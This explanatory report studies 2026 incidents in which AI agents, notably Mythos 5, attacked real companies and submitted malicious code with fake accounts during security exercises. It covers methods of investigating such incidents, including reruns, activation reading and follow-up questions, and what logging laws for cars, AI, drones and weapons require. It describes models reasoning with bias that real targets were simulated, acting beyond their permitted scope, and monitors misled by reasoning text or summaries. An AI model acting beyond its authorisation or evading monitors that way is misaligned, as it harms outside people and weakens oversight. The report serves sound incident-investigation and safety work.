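Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that once the model begins a course of action, it becomes increasingly likely to continue. This suggests repeating important limits to an agent just before risky actions.

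The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's website |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly only reading pages or data |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

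Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It stopped when it had a clear sign that it lacked permission. An investigator who looked only at the two models' actions would have seen two attacks on real systems during an exercise, and might have recommended the same remedy for both.

Reruns can also show whether a recorded action was typical. In the third July incident, an internal research model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when it reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the reruns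 that continued did so for a lasting reason, the model might never have stopped in them. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. In longer reruns, another model generates the tool results, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned. The earlier transcript also stays the same, so the model may be continuing conduct that it would not have begun. Editing can have side effects too. When the researchers wrote a neutral opening to the internal model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14% of reruns instead of 5.5%. Without that comparison, they might have attributed the whole effect of a meaningful opening to its content.

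### Reading activations

The fourth method is to look for information in the model's activations that doesn't appear in its text. Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at one point into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens scores how closely those activations match the average activations just before a given word in a large collection of text.

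Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated before 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the description indicated that a real Stripe page had loaded. The template lens detected signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

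These signals are hard to interpret. An autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and "a real Stripe page" may describe how the page looks rather than a belief about where it came from. The template lens result is a small difference in the strength of single words.

Anthropic also searched a tool's descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions for phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". It counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three of five descriptions of the same answer, and 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) met that threshold. Anthropic acknowledges an innocent explanation, which is that the model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation and the tool described the text accurately. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model carried on, while Anthropic found no reliable signal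 in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves, which seems right. An investigator could use them to choose where to ask questions or rerun the model, but they are too uncertain to establish that the model had the correct information but did not output it.

### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model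 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says nobody came to harm.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, the institute could not yet tell when the agent had "understood it was taking real world action". To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the moment just before the model submitted the code, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

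The researchers began with the summary that the software makes when a transcript grows too long. The original summary called real people and services "personas" and "sim", which would have presented the model's earlier misreading to it as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account existed long before the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls. Separately, they asked copies of the model about the situation.

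With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs that contained all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

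This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's test, where one plain line ended the original upload attempt every time. The tests differed in several ways that might explain the discrepancy. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to its plan. The institute put its clarifications in a long summary of work already under way, and that summary still listed the attack among the next steps. The model therefore had both a plan to attack and notes against it, and if momentum matters as much as Anthropic found, it was more likely to follow the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on scope would normally appear in the instructions rather than in a summary.

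The gap between answers and actions also appeared in other models. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

To test whether the reasoning was biased, the researchers listed 15 justifications they considered plainly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the presence of an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested. All the invalid justifications the researchers observed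 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not a real person, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. However, the researchers compiled the list from answers they had already seen, so the results are evidence of a bias but do not measure it precisely.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the question after every turn of the replays. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, reading only the tool calls and their results, judged that the evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and found evidence for a link in only one. This is a stronger test of bias than Anthropic's comparison with isolated tool results, because it tracks how the same model's answers changed as the evidence came in.

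In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, more than any other model. When it didn't try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5, which tried in 1% of runs, mostly wrote that such an attack was out of scope or harmful. A log may therefore contain no violation only because the violation was too difficult.

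### How much the reasoning text leaves out

These studies also provide evidence of how faithfully reasoning text reflects what drives a model. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the task might be a test of its alignment, but when asked afterwards about the task's purpose, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, but the reasoning text alone would have been misleading about what the model could infer. Anthropic cites its own tests of Mythos 5, and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues, for the more general finding that models don't always put everything they are thinking into words.

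Text can also mislead if the model describes harmful actions as harmless, even without intending to deceive. If the model does this routinely, a monitor that relies on the text, like the one that missed the PyPI attack, becomes less reliable. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Some providers show customers a summary written by another model instead of the agent's own reasoning. In the institute's replays with summarised reasoning, the summary contained a refusal to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. A refusal also appeared in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model was refusing to summarise, not that the agent was refusing to attack. An investigator with only the summary could easily conclude that the agent had refused.

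Investigators still need reasoning text. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without it. The text is usually the only record of which plans a model considered. It is most useful for finding out what a model noticed and planned, which investigators can check against its tool calls, and least reliable on why the model reached one conclusion rather than another.

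### Causes are easier to establish than beliefs

Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The reruns seem to be better evidence about cause. Researchers can test whether a limit at the end of the transcript makes the model stop by adding the limit and counting how often the model stops. Other AI models scored most of the results and may have misjudged many individual cases, but the same errors are likely to affect both sides of a comparison. Anthropic has the most confidence in results that compare conditions in this way.

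In the reruns, mild evidence that a target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, while a plain statement or a fresh reminder of scope made a large one. Opus 4.7 responded to signs of whether it had permission. The reruns also suggest that the internal research model carried on partly because it had no way to end the task. When Anthropic gave it a command to do so without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

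What Mythos 5 believed is much less certain. It may have believed the situation was simulated and thought the alternative very unlikely. It may have doubted that the situation was simulated and continued anyway. Or it may have had no settled view and produced whichever answer best fitted the question and the preceding text. Its changing answers fit the third possibility well, but they don't rule out the others. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions, including what it means for a model to hold a belief.

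An investigator may not need to establish what the model believed. Someone who fires into a building because it is probably empty has acted recklessly, whatever probability they had in mind. Similarly, Mythos 5 took the same risks about as often when it reasoned that the target might be real. People can use that finding to correct the model or restrict what it can do.

Both studies used simulations for the longer reruns, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere. A model that says a replay is simulated is correct, even if it was wrong to say so during the incident. Newer models also identify tests more often. In the institute's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of most of their analysis of the incident. As models get better at recognizing replays, it will become harder to use replays to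 explain real incidents.

### Tracing the behaviour back to training

Even a full explanation of one action does not explain why the model was inclined to act that way. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it found one decision that probably contributed.

Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first trained on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

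To check the effect, researchers resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through the process, using a wider range of such tasks. They then ran 12 test scenarios five times each and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks affected the tendency, but it can't show that the new version would have left PyPI alone.

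### What each method needs

All of these investigations depended on material that somebody had kept:

| Method | What must have been stored or remain accessible |
|---|---|
| Following the rules in a rule-based system | The conditions checked, the rules that applied, their ranking and the software version |
| Reading reasoning text | The full text, linked to the action that followed |
| Asking follow-up questions | Everything in the model's input at the chosen point, including instructions and any summary that replaced earlier text, and the exact model version |
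| Resampling | The same, plus the model's settings, its list of tools, and enough tool results for a simulator to respond realistically |
| Reading activations | The model's internal parameters, or saved activations, and tools that can interpret them |
| Tracing behaviour to training | Copies saved during training, samples of the training tasks, and a record of why developers included or removed them |

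The exact version matters because closely related models behave differently from the same starting point. In reruns from action 67, judged only on the next turn, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. An investigator with only Opus 5 might have concluded that the upload was a freak event.

Access is often the harder requirement. The UK institute had the full reasoning text for every model it analysed and could switch off the safeguards that would have blocked its replays, but it lacked the training information needed to test its explanation of the bias. The outside researchers at OpenAI could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A company that rents a model from a developer may be in an even weaker position, with only summaries of the model's reasoning, no access to activations and no control over when the developer withdraws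 the model.

Developers also need to keep versions they never released. The model in Anthropic's January incident was an early copy of Claude Opus 4.6, and the July incidents involved a research model meant only for internal use, among others. Rerunning the released Opus 4.6 would test a model that had received further training since the incident.

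## What the law requires to be recorded

The investigations of 2026 depended on transcripts and model versions that companies had mostly kept by choice. Legal recording duties can be compared by asking which systems they cover, what goes into the record, when the system stores it, how long it lasts and who may read it. The answers differ widely:

| System | What to record | When | For how long | Who may read it |
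|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars under the new UN rules | Changes in who is driving, fallbacks, motion, sensor data and images | At listed events, and around a trigger such as a collision | Apparently several months | "Authorized entities", which countries still have to define |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Automatically, throughout the system's life | At least six months | The companies that hold the logs, and authorities on request |
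| Large crewed aircraft | Flight data and cockpit sound | Continuously | Typically 25 hours on new aircraft | Mainly accident investigators |
| Small civil drones in the United States | Identity and position, which the drone only has to broadcast | Throughout the flight | No duty to store | Anyone in range |
| Autonomous weapons | No international list | – | – | Whoever national law allows |

### Two UN texts for driverless cars

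In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, every such vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The rules are set out in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice dated 30 July 2026 that gave the agreement's members six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't bind anyone before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it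 to take effect about a month after the vote.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but it doesn't change any country's law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it can't. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it. American companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but no federal regulation specifically covers driverless cars. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

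### What the DSSAD stores

The recording rules began as guidance, which the forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The drafters later moved the guidance into an annex of each regulation. A revised version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, describes two kinds of data:

- **Time-stamped events.** These include someone switching the automated system on or off, the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, and the car starting a fallback, such as pulling over.
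- **Time-series data.** These are measurements at regular intervals around a trigger such as a collision. They include the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

Camera images are part of the time-series data. The draft had left blank whether recording them was compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group drafting the recorder rules agreed in April 2026 to mark them "Mandatory", covering the period from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

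This requirement appears to remain in the approved regulation. In May the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted an amendment that inserted "Mandatory" in the annex and removed the brackets that marked the surrounding paragraphs as provisional. The forum then approved the regulation with a set of final changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists these changes. The list includes changes to the recording specifications, but no removal of the images or change to the seven seconds.

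The resolution of the images was still undecided in the week of the vote, according to *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Chen, 2026), a conference talk by a safety engineer at the transport research organisation TRL. A low-resolution image may show a traffic light but not its colour. Rain, darkness and motion blur make this worse, so a resolution that works in a car park may be useless on a wet motorway at night.

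Seven seconds is also fairly short. A car at 50 km/h travels about 97 metres in that time. The recording would probably show a pedestrian stepping into the road, but it may not show why the car was in the wrong lane. NHTSA chose its 20-second window for ordinary crash recorders with human drivers in mind, but a driverless car can also make its decisive mistake well before an impact.

### What the car's record can explain

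TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains why regulators want these data. Records of handovers between the car and a human driver help to establish who was responsible for driving at the time. Records of fallbacks show whether the car followed the correct procedure, and records of its lights, signals and braking show how it interacted with others on the road. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE, gives a more basic reason: with no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision.

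None of these items shows why the car made a decision. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist at a junction. The record shows that the automated system was on, that it had not issued a takeover request, and that it braked 0.4 seconds before the impact. The images show the cyclist in view for three seconds. Investigators can conclude that the system was driving and braked late, but not why. The software may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected them but wrongly predicted that they would turn. Investigators can't tell which unless the stored sensor information includes the objects the software had identified.

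Chen's abstract states that the images are meant to help investigators reconstruct the scene and assess responsibility, not to reproduce what the car perceived. The images may also be too few or too coarse for investigators to rerun the car's decision, which requires the exact input.

The problem is greater in cars that use a single neural network for everything from interpreting images to choosing a path. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan asked the drafters to consider special provisions for these "end-to-end" systems because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace to a root cause. A regulator could require a list of detected objects from a car with separate modules, but an end-to-end network may never produce one.

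### Choosing the trigger

The drafters left near misses to a second phase of work, so for now there may be no recorded images of a near miss. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they decided at a meeting in March 2026 that they first had to clarify what a near miss is and how recording it would improve safety.

The European Commission has tested measurements that could help with a definition. It used driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to examine how well simple indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores for comparing drivers or fleets, but a recording trigger must also very rarely fire during ordinary driving. If it fired wrongly in 1% of minutes, a robotaxi would save six false events in a ten-hour day.

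Crash recorders in heavy vehicles can save data after a sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system or the vehicle's last stop. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA, argues that none of these reliably indicates a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to keep the data for several months. The associations want to rely on a detected collision, together with either the airbag system or a new independent trigger. This would require much less storage, but a lorry that braked hard and narrowly missed someone would save no data.

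A third gap concerns the period after the car has stopped. In a paper for the October meeting, Britain raised open questions about what a car should record once it has reached a stable, lower-risk state, and after it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A stopped car can still be a danger, and if it has pulled over in front of a fire station, the most important evidence may be what it did in the next ten minutes.

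### Whether storage costs too much

The suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the UN rules but objected to parts of the recording duty. Its *Shaping the standard* warns that excessive retention could raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create bottlenecks in showing compliance, but gives no figures.

A rough calculation suggests that storing the images is affordable. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each storing ten compressed images a second at 200 kB per image. Fourteen seconds of images takes 224 MB, and ten such events take 2.24 GB. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost less than five cents a month. The car must also send the data somewhere or protect it on board, and a higher resolution would raise the cost. Even so, the objection is much stronger against continuous video, or a trigger that fires several times a day, than against fourteen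 seconds of images after a collision.

Regulators had already faced a similar dispute over crash recorders for ordinary cars. Industry preferred two samples a second because ten would take more work, but regulators wanted ten so that investigators could reconstruct accidents, and the group chose ten. A car at 100 km/h moves 14 metres between samples at two a second and less than 3 metres at ten, so the lower rate could easily miss a brief steering correction.

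### Who may read the car's record

The draft guidance on applying the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to make DSSAD data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is in the car or elsewhere. Sidley adds that the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' side needed a hacker to recover the crash data. Such an interface could have let the police read the car's copy without Tesla's help, though it would not have stopped Tesla from losing track of its own copy.

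The rules are much less clear about who may use the interface. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained to NHTSA that the draft global regulation gives access to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. The objection is reasonable, because a police officer investigating a fatal crash and an insurer looking for reasons to refuse a claim have different needs, and in the United States the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches may apply to the police.

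The Alliance also worries about lawsuits. It argues that DSSAD data, incident reports and internal safety documents together create an extensive body of evidence, which American courts can order a company to hand over. It wants protection for internal safety analyses, so that the other side can't use them as admissions. This request has some merit, because engineers may write less candidly if a jury could read their doubts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the recorder's data, because sensors record the same readings whether or not a court can see them.

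Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to widen access to operational data by letting state and local authorities collect it. It also wants each incident report to state whether the car was outside its permitted conditions, whether a system failed, whether the car asked someone to take over or began a fallback, and whether a remote operator was involved. It says companies should also report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without them.

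### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the broadest logging duty of any of these laws. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or manage critical infrastructure. It does not cover most of the machines discussed so far, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves detailed requirements for vehicles and civil aircraft to the laws for those products.

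Article 12 requires that such a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. It defines these by their purpose. The log must capture events relevant to three things:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially
- monitoring by the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its name) once it is on the market
- monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses it)

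The law sets a specific minimum list of what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Neither list includes the reasons for a decision. If a company uses an AI agent to screen job applications, a log with the time, the application's number, the software version and the score might satisfy Article 12, even without any of the agent's reasoning text. Article 12 could be read more strictly, because a provider may be unable to identify some risks without knowing how the agent reached its scores. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main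 elements, but the article doesn't require the system to store a reason at the time. The company could therefore write the explanation afterwards, from whatever the log contains.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. A six-month retention period would have ended before Anthropic discovered the Claude incident of January 2026, about seven months after it happened. However, the incident occurred during a cybersecurity test, which the Act's high-risk rules would probably not have covered.

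The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Which dates apply depends on the final amended text.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

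Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider therefore shouldn't replace a faulty model and delete the old one before it reports.

The deadlines start only when someone notices the incident, so a provider that never reads its logs can go months without triggering them. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor the system and to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

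Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty is more relevant to the agent incidents of 2026 than the logging rules are, but it doesn't specify what a transcript must contain.

### Aircraft and drones

Flight-recorder rules were written for large crewed aircraft, and most drones fall outside them. The main US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, don't require a recorder. They do require the operator to report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The remote identification rule doesn't require the drone to store the positions it broadcasts, so there may be no record of the flight if nobody receives the broadcast.

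In the EU, operators of medium-risk drones must keep information about their flights, including any unusual technical or operational events, for three years. That is far longer than the 25 hours of data an aircraft's recorder holds, but the information can be much less detailed. An entry such as "lost link for four minutes, landed safely" would give investigators very little information about what the drone decided in those four minutes. Regulators certify the largest and riskiest drones more like crewed aircraft and can require a recorder as part of that process. For a drone with a remote pilot, they would also need a record from the ground station, since the drone can't store what the pilot saw on the screen.

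The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a record of reasons. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, asks developers to record the operational data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user, and to provide a way to retrieve that data. Developers have to work out which data an investigator would need. For a neural network that recognises runways, this could mean storing the camera image, the network's output and its confidence.

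The paper is guidance rather than law, though EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025. It covers only AI that assists people or works with them. A drone that chooses its route without a person is more autonomous, so a record of its decisions matters even more.

### Weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not require weapons to keep logs. It does require commanders to prevent breaches and report them to the competent authorities. A commander can't easily do that without some record of what the weapon did, but the law lets each country decide what that record contains.

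National policies are also general. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for clear feedback to operators about the system's status, and for auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation. The auditability requirement helps someone check how engineers built a weapon, but the directive doesn't list what the weapon must store during an attack.

To fill this gap, Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that states should require logging or interpretable models, so that courts can assess whether harm was foreseeable and who caused it. He adds that logs alone may not help victims, because states can often claim immunity from lawsuits, and even when a case goes ahead, victims may find it nearly impossible to obtain evidence about a classified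 system. A logging duty for weapons therefore also needs a rule on access, such as one allowing an inspector with a security clearance to read the log on a court's behalf.

Mako's discussion of human control suggests that weapon logs should record when each target appeared on the operator's screen and what information came with it. He cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets after an average of 20 seconds. A log that stored only each operator's name and decision would show that a person had approved every strike. The additional records would let a court see how little time the operator had spent and what they could have checked.

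On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a nonbinding text could improve recording if it listed the data a weapon should store, because armed forces could then include the list in their contracts with manufacturers, but it could not require a state to show the record to anyone else.

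### The conflict with privacy

A driverless car films everyone it passes, and an AI agent's transcript may contain a user's medical questions or a colleague's private emails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. But investigators often can't say which records they need until something has gone wrong.

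The two aims are partly compatible, since preventing and investigating accidents is a legitimate purpose under the GDPR. The law requires a justification for each kind of data and each retention period. The possibility that data will be needed later is a poor justification for keeping every image for ten years, but a much better one for keeping fourteen seconds of data around a collision.

Existing rules and proposals contain several compromises, each of which costs an investigator something:

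| Compromise | How it protects people | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Save images only around a trigger | The car soon overwrites its pictures of most passers-by | Any harm that doesn't set off the trigger |
| Leave out identity, place and time | The record alone doesn't reveal whose journey it was | An easy way to match it with other records |
| Show a car's on/off history on its display, but restrict access to the times | Other people who use the car can't trace the owner's movements | A quick answer to who was driving at a particular moment |
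| Reserve recordings mainly for safety investigations | People can speak freely without expecting publication | Evidence for courts and victims |

Crash recorders in ordinary cars use the second approach. The rules published on EUR-Lex exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the recording. They require the recorder to note when a fault has stopped a sensor working, which reveals nothing personal and prevents the kind of doubt that the exoskeleton's zeros caused. This approach suits a device that measures how hard a car braked, but it would not work for many norm violations by autonomous systems, because investigators can't tell whether a drone entered a restricted zone without knowing where it was and when.

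The draft DSSAD guidance proposes keeping the recorded times but limiting who can see them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is still concerned that the car's display could expose location data. For example, a rental customer could look up where the previous driver had been. The display could avoid this by showing only whether the automated system is on and when that last changed, with all other data available only through the protected interface.

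In the United States, federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing audio from cockpit voice recorders, though the board can release relevant parts of a transcript. Pilots accept a microphone in their workplace partly because of such limits. A similar rule for AI agents could let a company keep full transcripts for investigating incidents but forbid managers from using them to assess employees.

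Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can also ask an organisation to keep it when it would otherwise delete it. The organisation can then store the data but generally can't use it for anything else without that person's consent. A cyclist hit by a driverless car could use this right to preserve the car's images, if the cyclist knows they exist and asks before the car or the company deletes them. Companies could remove that burden by automatically keeping the record whenever someone reports an injury and deleting everything else on schedule.

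## Deciding who answers for a harmful violation

When the record of a harmful violation reaches a court, a regulator or a commander, someone will ask who is responsible. That can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another:

| Question | What a record can help to show | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused the harm? | The order of events, and what changes when investigators rerun a decision | Which events to consider as possible causes |
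| Who is to blame? | What each person knew, saw and approved, and when | What a careful person would have known and done |
| Who is liable? | The facts that the law asks about | Which legal standard applies, and whether the facts meet it |
| Who has to explain? | Who held which role on the day | Whether anyone can make them answer |

The people who are liable, accountable and to blame are often different. Under some product laws, a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. A minister may have to explain a drone flight to parliament without having known about it, because accountability in Bovens's sense can come with the office. A safety driver who reads messages for a minute on an empty road deserves some blame but has caused no harm.

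### What the car in Tempe decided

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's log was detailed enough for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, to reconstruct what the software had concluded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence, shortened here:

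| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | It continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | It continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or travelling along the next lane | It continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then travelling along the next lane | It continued |
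| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | It suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

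Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. If the car had braked immediately instead, and the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to engage, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph rather than 39. The log is therefore good evidence that the delay made the impact much worse.

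### One driver and one company

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in the death of Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by one of its self-driving cars (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

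Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time.

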